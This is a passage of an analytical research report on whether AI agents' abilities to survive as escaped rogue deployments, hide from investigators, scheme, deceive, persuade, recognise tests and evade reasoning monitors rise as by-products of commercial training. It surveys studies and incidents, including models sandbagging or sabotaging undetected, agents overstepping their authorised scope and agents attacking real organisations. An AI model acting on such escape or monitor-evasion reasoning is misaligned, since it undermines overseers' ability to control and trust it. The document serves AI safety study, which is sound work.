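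The difference matters for an escaped agent because most of its daily tasks would be short. Paying for a server or moving a file might take a person half an hour. The agent would need to do such tasks thousands of times without a disastrous mistake, which is closer to what Vending-Bench tests. It would need a long time horizon for occasional larger projects, such as breaking into a well-defended network or building a new tool.

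How soon agents might manage projects that take a person a month or more depends on how quickly their time horizon doubles. As an illustration, going from 16 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) would take about 3.4 doublings, and reaching a thousand hours, or about six working months, would take about 6. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Later measurements also give about four months.

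| Target at a 50% success rate | Doublings from 16 hours | At four months per doubling | At seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | About 14 months | About 24 months |
| 1,000 hours | 6 | About 24 months | About 42 months |

Projecting the faster rate forward from spring 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, suggests that an agent would complete half of all month-long software projects by about the middle of 2027. This assumes that the trend continues well beyond the longest tasks anyone has measured, and that 16 hours was the true value rather than the minimum. Such an agent might still be unable to operate alone for a month, since it would fail half the time and the calculation leaves out everything an agent has to do besides its project.

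### Surviving for 180 days

An agent's survival depends more on its daily risk of a fatal mistake than on the length of the longest task it can complete. In a hypothetical example, an agent with a 99% chance each day of avoiding such a mistake has about a 16% chance of lasting 180 days (0.99^180). Raising the daily chance to 99.9% would raise the 180-day chance to about 84%, though the improvement would be barely noticeable in a one-day test.

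The lower figure is close to what Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed in 2025. The model kept selling for 102 simulated days on average, which would mean a risk of about 1% a day that it would stop, if the risk were constant. The message limit cut some runs short, so the true risk may have been lower.

This arithmetic treats every serious error as final. If an agent can repair some of them, the daily risk is the chance of a serious error multiplied by the share it fails to repair in time.

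| Chance of a serious error each day | Share of errors repaired | Chance of lasting 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 16% |
| 1% | 50% | 41% |
| 1% | 90% | 84% |
| 10% | 90% | 16% |
| 10% | 99% | 84% |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the rise in time horizons seems to come largely from agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. This is important because an agent that makes ten times as many serious errors as another can survive just as well if it is good enough at fixing them. Developers want both reliability and adaptability for ordinary work, and an agent would need both to keep itself running.

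Backup copies would help too. If three copies ran separately, each with a 16% chance of lasting 180 days, at least one would survive about 42% of the time, and more often if the survivors could replace those that failed. But this assumes that the copies fail independently, and Claudius and Seymour Cash are a small real example of why they might not.

The daily risk is unlikely to stay constant, either. The worst runs in Vending-Bench went wrong early, when the agent misunderstood its first deliveries, and runs that established a routine tended to last. An agent that survived its first few weeks might be less likely to fail than the calculation suggests. But if somebody were looking for the agent, the risk could grow as evidence against it accumulated.

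### From customers to opponents

Much of what an agent learns by running a shop would also be useful to an agent in hiding. The hidden agent would have to know which servers it had paid for, check whether a transfer had gone through, stay within a budget and keep to its plan after a setback. Early agents were bad at all of this, and later ones are clearly better.

In terms of the table, an opponent lowers the share of errors that an agent can repair, even if the agent is no less skilful. The vending agents could recover because their business was still there when they returned to it. Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed and did nothing useful for more than 700 messages. Eventually it noticed the date on an old email, realised that its goods had arrived, and made some sales. The delay cost it only the daily fee. An agent in hiding that did nothing for that long might lose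 its servers. Some of its errors would also be impossible to repair, however quickly it acted. For example, if it revealed its location to an investigator, the investigator would still know it afterwards.

The agents in these experiments also relied on people. Anthropic never let Claudius make a purchase without checking with a person. Andon Labs helped the agents running its real machines with ordering and restocking when they asked, for a fee, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Claudius once mistook a vote on what to call its manager for an election and announced that a member of staff was now chief executive, and the people running the project had to take control back from him. Even in the simulation, an agent received a standard message to carry on whenever it stopped using its tools. An escaped agent could easily write a program to send itself that message, but replacing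 the people who provide a bank account and rescue it from swindlers would be much harder.

The best evidence of how AI shopkeepers handle opposition comes from people and agents who tried to cheat them. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius became good at dealing with honest customers but remained easy to fool. It and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which American law forbids, until another employee warned them. Opus 4.8 reportedly had trouble with hostile agents too, so at least in these cases, the models were better at friendly business than at dealing with opponents.

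Developers have good reason to make agents harder to defraud, because companies don't want agents that can be talked into giving away their goods. This would also make an escaped agent harder to trick into revealing itself. It would do little against an investigator who traces the agent's payments without contacting it and asks the hosting company to switch off its servers. The dishonest suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 want the agent's money but have no reason to put it out of business, and even RepliBench's persistence tasks don't include anyone trying to track the agent down.

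## Tests of deception, strategic judgement and covert action

A rogue agent would have to deal with investigators as well as dishonest suppliers. In early 2026, METR was unusually well placed to judge how agents would cope, because it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies told it how they used these models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary.

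The strong areas included finding vulnerabilities, making code more efficient and rebuilding existing programs. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can now do this for programs that would take a person weeks. A tester can check the result by comparing how the two programs behave.

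METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### No buyers, or no easy way to keep score

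METR saw agents do weeks of difficult engineering and still fall short at stealth, which is the clearest sign so far that agents lag at abilities customers do not pay for. The replication tests had also found agents weak at persistence, but many of those tasks required harder engineering, which could explain the weakness. Technical difficulty is a less convincing explanation for METR's result.

Another explanation is that stealth is hard to score and therefore hard to train with RL. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes, but a business strategy may take a year to produce a result, which may be due to luck. An agent learning to hide from skilled investigators would need to practise against them, and their time is expensive.

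The two explanations make different predictions about hard-to-check abilities that customers pay for, and about easy-to-check abilities that customers do not pay for.

| | Cheap to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers pay for it** | Software projects, finding vulnerabilities: strong | Strategic judgement: weaker |
| **No established market** | Copying a model to another machine: strong by early 2026 | Stealth, modelling hostile investigators: weaker |

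The ease of checking an ability fits these results better than customer demand for it does. Companies pay executives and consultants a great deal for strategic judgement, but agents are still weak at it. Claude models quickly became good at self-replication in Palisade's test, even though nobody buys that ability. These are only a handful of abilities, though, and copying a model is close to work that developers need done anyway.

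Stealth could lag for years if the cause is a lack of buyers. But if it lags because it is hard to score, the gap may close sooner, since strategic judgement is also hard to score and developers have a strong commercial reason to solve that problem. They might, for example, train agents in long simulations against competent rivals. An agent that learned to anticipate a business rival this way might also be better at anticipating an investigator.

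Developers train agents to be open with their users, so an agent might also do badly at a stealth task because it isn't trying very hard. METR's evidence came from only six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, along with company information and public reports. It covers models from one period, so it shows that a gap existed but not whether the gap was growing.

### What tests of scheming measure

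Researchers have some evidence of how scheming by AI models has changed over time. Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that the developer or user would not accept. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published a set of scheming tests in December 2024 and later ran newer models through them. Its *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) reports that more capable models schemed more often on average, were more proactive and made more thorough plans. But the results varied widely between tasks, and some of the more capable models schemed significantly less on certain tasks and more on others.

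Apollo told models to pursue a goal at all costs, hoping to override their own inclinations and so measure their ability, but later decided that this had not worked. A model that schemes in 70% of attempts isn't necessarily better at scheming than one that schemes in 30%, because it may just be more willing. Any rate above zero shows that a model is capable of simple scheming. The quality of the plans is better evidence of ability than the rates, although Apollo thought the most extreme plan it saw would probably have failed even in the simplified test setting.

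Apollo tested an earlier version of Claude Opus 4 and the released version. When Apollo gave the models a goal without emphasis, or no goal at all, the released version schemed about half as often as the earlier one. When Apollo told them to put the goal above everything else, the two versions showed no significant difference in how often they schemed. Anthropic's later training seems to have made the model less inclined to scheme by default, but there is no sign that it reduced the model's ability to scheme.

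Later models do not show a steady rise in scheming. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that in July 2026 the group found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, published with that model, reports that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks, though still rarely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay within its authorised scope.

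These results mostly measure models' inclination to scheme, which seems to rise and fall from one release to the next. They are little evidence of how well a model would scheme if it tried. *SchemeArena* (2026) separately tests whether agents scheme voluntarily and then whether they can carry out a scheme when given guidance. The models tested include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but none of the newest ones.

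Outside the laboratory, *Scheming in the wild* (2026) counted five times as many reported incidents in March 2026 as in October 2025, but wider use of agents and more reporting could explain much of the increase. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

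### Deception in games

Games let researchers study deception and opponent modelling in settings where the AI has no overseer to evade. Researchers have done this for some time with Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) recount that Meta's CICERO system reached human-level play in 2022, and that other researchers later showed it had deceived other players even though Meta had trained it to be honest.

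In a game designed by Casey and colleagues, four agents choose between four rooms. Three contain food and one is a "death room", and only one agent knows which room that is. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents sharing score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. If all four avoid it and spread out as evenly as possible, two must share, so the average score is 1.5. If one enters the death room, the other three can each have a food room and score 2. The informed agent so has a modest incentive to let another agent enter the death room, although it can also get the top score honestly.

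The informed agent deceived in 73% of 392 games, although nobody told the agents to deceive. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues count staying silent as deception, so these rates are higher than rates of lying alone would be. Grok 4.6 usually kept quiet or went along with a plan that put another agent in the death room, while the two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent.

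Deception did not become less common in the more capable models of a family, but it didn't consistently increase with ability either. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most honest of the eight models, is the middle model of its family. Casey and colleagues also sharply reduced deception in a smaller open model, to 6% with honesty training and to 0% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran. The rates therefore reflect a model's inclination to deceive more than its skill at deceiving.

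Two other results are more informative about skill. When all the agents knew that one of them had inside information, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model. The models may have been keeping track of what the others knew and deceiving them when they were unlikely to suspect it, which is a basic part of acting covertly. But knowing that someone had inside information might also have prompted the other agents to ask direct questions that were awkward to dodge.

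The uninformed agents were less impressive. They often challenged honest warnings, and those that did entered the death room twice as often as those that didn't. So even the latest models can judge poorly whether another agent is telling the truth, at least when they have about a minute to decide.

The evidence is mixed on whether deception helps agents win. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) studied 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors try to keep the crew from voting them out. The impostors mostly gave evasive answers rather than outright lies. They were more evasive under pressure, but this rarely improved their chances of winning.

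Other work found that stronger models were better at deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by O'Gara in which they deceived other players more effectively because they were more persuasive in discussion. *WOLF* (2025) cites a benchmark in which larger models were better at concealing lies but not necessarily more honest. If persuasiveness explains O'Gara's result, then a skill that many customers pay for made the models better at deception, which customers dislike.

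Deceiving players in a game is still much easier than hiding from an investigator. The players can question an agent but can't search its files or trace its payments, and the game is soon over. Lying is also part of Among Us, so a model has less reason to hold back there than in a company's computer system. But concealment also happens outside games. Casey and colleagues cite a case reported by METR in which about 1,200 agents worked together through a message board that nobody had authorised. Some of them tried out methods of disguising where their solutions had come from.

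### Persuasion, which has buyers

Persuasion also requires an agent to deal with people, but it has an established market. Canvassers for the British fundraising firm AppcoUK, for example, raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023 by talking to potential donors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with these canvassers and other skilled persuaders in four experiments involving almost 19,000 conversations.

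In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position before and after a text conversation. AI shifted their opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Practising against the AI reduced the debaters' disadvantage but did not eliminate it.

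In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

These results are strong evidence that current models can outdo experts at persuasion, a skill that sellers pay for. Earlier AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average. But persuasion is also easy to score, because a short survey or a donation shows at once whether it worked, so the models' success fits both explanations of METR's contrast.

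The AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at about a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

This method would probably work less well on an investigator, who would have more claims and more time to check them. The people in the experiments did not check claims, and their sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. An agent could exploit this when recruiting a human helper or reassuring a busy supervisor.

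The effect on opinions also faded. In a follow-up, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An agent that needed someone's help for six months would probably have to keep talking to them.

### Recognising a test

An agent acting covertly needs to know when someone is watching. One OpenAI training run suggests that models can get better at this without being trained for it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examines part of the RL training for o3, before any safety training. The training tasks were meant to improve the model's general abilities and included no alignment tasks. Over this period, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

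The model also thought more about how its work would be graded or monitored, and sometimes searched for the program that would score it. In one test, this kind of reasoning increased even though the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Cotra expected something close to this, arguing that ordinary grading would reward a model for predicting its graders.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo thinks that other developers should expect the same from RL. He points out in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that awareness also rose while Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.5. It rose even in a small OpenAI training run from which the researchers had removed every example that mentioned being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that RL strongly increased awareness in OLMo 3, a model with openly available training data, after another stage of training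 had reduced it.

Ordinary RL isn't the only cause of evaluation awareness. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness on one set of tests rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training, and that Anthropic found those tests very similar to ones it had used in training. So the model may have learned to recognise that kind of test rather than become better at noticing oversight in general.

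Awareness of a test can change how a model behaves. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers removed remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they added such remarks. But in one of the tests that OpenAI followed through o3's training, the rate of bad behaviour ended close to where it started, even as the model thought more about oversight. So awareness can grow without making a model more inclined to misbehave.

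The 20.6% figure also depends on what the model wrote down. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. Even recognising every test would be only a small part of what covert action requires, because an investigator might do nothing that looks like a test.

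### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI systems to monitor that text for signs of misconduct. An exercise inside Anthropic suggests that reading this text makes misconduct much easier to catch. A METR researcher who played a misbehaving agent there could defeat the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes.

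Such monitoring became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's technical documentation as calling the overall change "a substantial decrease".

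These tests are better evidence of ability than most of the scheming results because OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. Astra became more capable of covert action while its alignment scores improved, so a developer that measured only how often its models misbehave would have missed the increase in capability.

It is less clear that general training caused the loss of monitorability. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as using looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The safety experts Fortune spoke to were not necessarily claiming that this had made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. They were more worried that other companies would copy the design and take it further. If the design contributed, the loss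 of monitorability would be a side effect of making the model more efficient, which developers have strong commercial reasons to do.

Astra also weakens one of METR's reasons for thinking that monitoring would work, which was that the most advanced models in the spring of 2026 still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. But OpenAI has seen no evidence of Astra hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. If so, an agent planning a long and difficult covert operation would still have to write much of the plan where a monitor could read it.

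## Statistical and training studies of whether abilities improve together

Most of the results so far cover one ability at a time, so they can show that it rose but not that training for paid work caused the rise. Researchers can look for by-product improvement more directly by comparing many models to see which abilities rise together, or by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others.

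### How to find a general factor

Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists sum this up in a single general factor. Krakauer treats 39 AI models as the people and 14 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) as the mental tests.

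The table below shows the method with invented scores for four models.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Science | General score | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 40 | −1.8 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 | −0.8 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 60 | 2.3 | 50 |

The general score comes from the coding, maths and science columns. The researcher rescales each column to an average of zero and the same spread, then finds the weights that make the weighted sum of the columns vary most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to one, or the sum could grow without limit. The weights are 0.64 for coding and 0.54 each for maths and science. Model B is slightly below average at coding (−0.45), slightly above at maths (0.45) and well below at science (−1.34), so its general score is 0.64 × (−0.45) + 0.54 × 0.45 + 0.54 × (−1.34), or about −0.8.

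Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component. In the example it accounts for 78% of the variation in the three columns. The calculation did not include the hacking scores, so we can use them to test whether another ability follows the general factor. The models rank A, B, C, D on the general score and A, C, B, D on the hacking test, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

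### How much one factor explains

Early studies of language models found a very strong general factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models that had completed only the first stage of training, on text. One component explained nearly 80% of the variation in their scores, and three components explained about 97%. The second component emphasised maths and coding, and the third mainly programming.

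Ruan and colleagues also used simple benchmarks to predict how well models would do as agents. They fitted their formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks. Programming skill mattered most in the prediction. Training on agent tasks was much less common then than now, so this is fairly good historical evidence that some ability to act as an agent was a by-product of other training.

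Other analyses found different numbers of factors. Ruan and colleagues cite one in which a single factor explained 85% of the variation and another in which it took three factors to explain 82%. The *ADELE technical blog* partly attributes such conflicts to sets of tests that don't cover the relevant abilities. For example, a set of tests with nothing on concealment can't show whether concealment belongs to the general factor.

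The best-known general score today is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, individual benchmarks soon become too easy, so Epoch uses models that took several benchmarks to place them all on one scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the basic formula:

Predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

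A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

In late 2025, Epoch AI examined what the general factor leaves out. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured about half the variation in the data behind the index. That is well below Ruan and colleagues' figure, but the two aren't strictly comparable because Epoch used newer benchmarks and had to estimate many missing scores.

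A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and comparatively bad at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

Epoch offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But for an ability that no customer wants, such as concealment, progress on other abilities would help only in the deep world.

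Epoch points out that the Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. The maths gap has since shrunk. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general score on maths and still above it on software. Anthropic may have trained harder on maths, or its other training may have begun to carry over to maths, and we can't tell which from the scores.

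### Which dangerous abilities follow the factor

The general factor in these studies mostly reflects skills that somebody pays for. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are "economically valuable", among other things, and the general index includes almost no tests of hacking. Researchers have to test a dangerous ability separately to find out whether it correlates with the general factor.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, extracted a general score from 12 ordinary benchmarks and compared it with the results of 26 chat models on a range of safety tests. They scored the tests so that higher meant safer. The table reverses the sign for dangerous traits, so a positive figure means that more capable models showed more of the trait.

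| What the test measured | Correlation with general score |
|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge of biology | 0.88 |
| Hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity | 0.86 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Hazardous knowledge of chemistry | 0.81 |
| Agreeing with users to please them | 0.67 |
| Seeking power in text adventure games | 0.46 |
| Giving in to tricks meant to get past refusals | 0.28 to 0.43 |

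For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Scores on knowledge tests correlated strongly with the general factor, whether the knowledge was benign, such as ethics, or dangerous, such as weapons. Scores on conduct tests correlated with it less strongly, which fits the distinction between ability and inclination. A model's general score poorly predicted whether it would seek power.

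These results provide less evidence about models' ability to act. Answering questions about cyberattacks is easier than carrying them out, and none of these tests required a model to hide, replicate or stay in operation.

In newer work on hacking, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of turning a known weakness into a working attack, and found that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance. The AI Security Institute reports that a later version of the model was the first to complete both of the Institute's simulated network attacks. The Institute attributed the model's cyber skill to general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured performance*. That would make the skill a by-product of those improvements. But customers do pay for hacking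 ability, so direct training is also plausible.

Self-replication ability also seems to correlate with the factor. Success in the Fudan tests correlated with general ability and with coding, and Palisade's researchers link replication to coding skill. It is less clear whether concealment correlates with the factor, because results on deception often reflect both a model's skill at deceiving and its willingness to do so.

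### What correlations cannot show

Two abilities can rise together without either helping the other. A child's shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age, but neither causes the other to increase. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was almost as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). But Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will correlate strongly almost regardless of what they measure. For example, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the newer of those two would outscore the older on nearly any test.

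Two abilities can also be strongly correlated when one improves much less than the other. If an agent's concealment score rose by one point whenever its general score rose by ten, the two scores would be perfectly correlated, but the carry-over share in the toy model would be only 0.1. Epoch's separate indices for maths, software and hacking don't help measure the size of such gains, because Epoch scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

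Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Developers rely heavily on RL to train reasoning models, so RL seems to have raised scores on a broad set of tests. However, many of those tests cover maths and coding, which developers train models on directly.

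### Training on maths alone

A training experiment can separate cause from coincidence, because the researchers know what the model practised. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model with about 14 billion parameters, on maths problems only, rewarding each correct answer. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later trained the same model on 48,000 problems from the earlier study's maths data.

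The table shows the model's scores before and after training on every subject that both studies tested. The carry-over share here is the gain in points on a subject divided by the average gain on the three maths tests that both studies used.

| Test | Huan and colleagues | Carry-over share | Cheng and colleagues | Carry-over share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (trained) | 27.6 → 60.5 | | 34.6 → 48.6 | |
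| Programming | 29.7 → 40.6 | 0.33 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 0.42 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 → 57.7 | 0.46 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 0.35 |
| Medical exam questions | 37.6 → 40.2 | 0.08 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 0.06 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 → 74.0 | 0.19 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 0.97 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 → 70.0 | 0.02 | 66.2 → 59.6 | −0.47 |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7 → 40.7 | 0.15 | 35.8 → 29.1 | −0.48 |
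| Planning | 10.7 → 65.4 | 1.66 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 0.84 |
| Questions about a passage | 10.0 → 28.2 | 0.55 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 2.99 |

The studies agree fairly well on programming and science, which, like maths, need several steps of reasoning. They disagree on following instructions and avoiding invented facts, where one found small gains and the other found losses. Both used the same model and training data from the same source, so details of the training or testing must have caused the difference.

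The last two rows are the least reliable. The planning score before training was 10.7 in one study and 54.3 in the other, although both studies used the same model. A model that hasn't learned to answer in the expected format can fail a test it has the ability to pass, so RL may have improved the model's formatting more than its planning.

This affects the earlier study's main result. Huan and colleagues define a "transferability index" as the average percentage gain on other tests divided by the average percentage gain on maths. They report 79.6% for other reasoning tasks and 29.3% for tasks that need little reasoning. Leaving out the planning test lowers the first figure to about 15%, and leaving out the questions about a passage lowers the second to about 5%. The carry-over is still positive, but much smaller than the reported figures suggest.

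### When training lowers other abilities

Cheng and colleagues tested more subjects than the earlier study and found several losses. Their maths-trained Qwen model's score for using tools fell from 30.9 to 22.7. The model gained 2.6 points on one other programming test and lost 0.2 on another, so its average gain in coding was about a fifth of its gain in maths.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size, and the pattern partly reversed. Gemma's tool use rose from 43.3 to 52.6, while its planning fell from 69.3 to 65.0. Gemma had already had further training before the experiment, and it gained only about three points on the three shared maths tests, so there was less improvement to carry over.

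The maths training improved the Qwen model's reasoning but also made it worse at judging when to refuse requests, though nobody had trained it to behave badly. On two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, its scores fell from 29.4 to 21.0 and from 74.0 to 66.3.

Adding 5,000 coding problems to the maths data improved both coding and maths. The model scored 30.2 on one programming contest test, compared with 23.6 after training on maths alone, and 46.2 on a difficult maths competition, compared with 33.1. This suggests that training on two related skills can help both. But the model's tool-use score fell a little further, to 20.6.

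Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions instead of earning rewards for its own attempts, did more damage than RL. When Huan and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on maths solutions from a larger model, its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3 and its programming score from 29.7 to 21.9. They also tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that were good at maths had not improved in other areas. The models trained with RL did better than the fine-tuned ones.

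A developer would probably notice and repair a loss in tool use, but might never notice the loss of an ability that isn't rewarded. Forgetting could therefore cancel some of the improvement in such an ability that comes from other training.

### How RL changes a model's choice of strategy

To explain why gains carry over to some tasks and not others, Cheng and colleagues propose that a model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and that RL changes how often it picks each strategy. They compared 16 answers from the untrained Qwen model with 16 from the maths-trained one on each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the untrained model had not used in its 16 attempts, although it might have used it if given more.

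In their simplified mathematical model, training leaves only the strategies that the training tasks support most strongly, and keeps the original proportions among them. The chance of picking a strategy that works on a new task is then:

Original chance of strategies that survive and work / Original chance of all strategies that survive

Suppose an agent that meets an obstacle tries another route 20% of the time, asks for help 30% of the time and waits 50% of the time. Training on paid work rewards trying another route and asking for help, so the agent stops waiting. On an escape task where only another route works, its chance of picking the right strategy rises from 20% to 40% (0.2 / 0.5). If it has to hide from an investigator and only waiting works, its chance falls from 50% to zero.

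Real training is less extreme than this, and an agent may be able to tell that the new situation calls for something different. But the example shows how the same training could make an agent better at escaping but worse at hiding. The benefit to an unpaid task depends on whether the paid tasks reward the strategies it needs, so two tasks that look alike may benefit very differently.

There is also evidence that RL can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. When the untrained Qwen model had 1,024 attempts at each problem in a maths competition, it solved 90% of them at least once. The maths-trained model solved 83%, although its success rate on a single attempt had doubled. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is two problems, but Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern on several other tests. On a type of puzzle that the untrained model rarely solved, however,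 the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

Either change would matter to an escaped agent mainly in tasks it can safely attempt many times, such as looking for a poorly defended server.

### Carry-over to near and distant skills

For skills close to the training task, these experiments suggest a carry-over share of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. The results for programming and science after training the Qwen model on maths fall in that range. In the toy model, the ability that customers do not pay for would take five years to become dangerous at a share of 0.2 and two years at 0.5.

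The experiments give no stable figure for more distant skills. The shares run from about −0.6 for tool use to nearly 1 for common sense about time, and the sign sometimes changes between studies or models. Points on different tests also aren't equivalent, because five points may be easy to gain on one and very hard on another. When Cheng and colleagues nearly doubled the computing power, their earlier results predicted maths scores well but were less reliable for the untrained skills of coding and planning.

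Frontier developers train much larger models on a far wider range of tasks than maths, so their models might gain more than these figures suggest. In OpenAI's o3 run, awareness of being tested rose without any training on alignment tasks, which shows that RL on a broad mix of tasks can improve at least one takeover-relevant ability. But we can't calculate a share from this run, because awareness and general progress aren't measured on a common scale.

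Neither maths study tested weeks-long work or tasks against an adaptive opponent. Their results make some carry-over from coding to self-replication likely, since setting up a copy is largely technical work. They don't show whether the carry-over to hiding from a competent investigator is large, close to zero or negative.

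## Incidents in which agents showed abilities nobody had ordered

In the summer of 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations, although nobody had told them to. These incidents can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens, and they seldom isolate a cause. Their one advantage over the training studies is that some of the agents worked for days on real networks with real defences.

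### How the Hugging Face attack began

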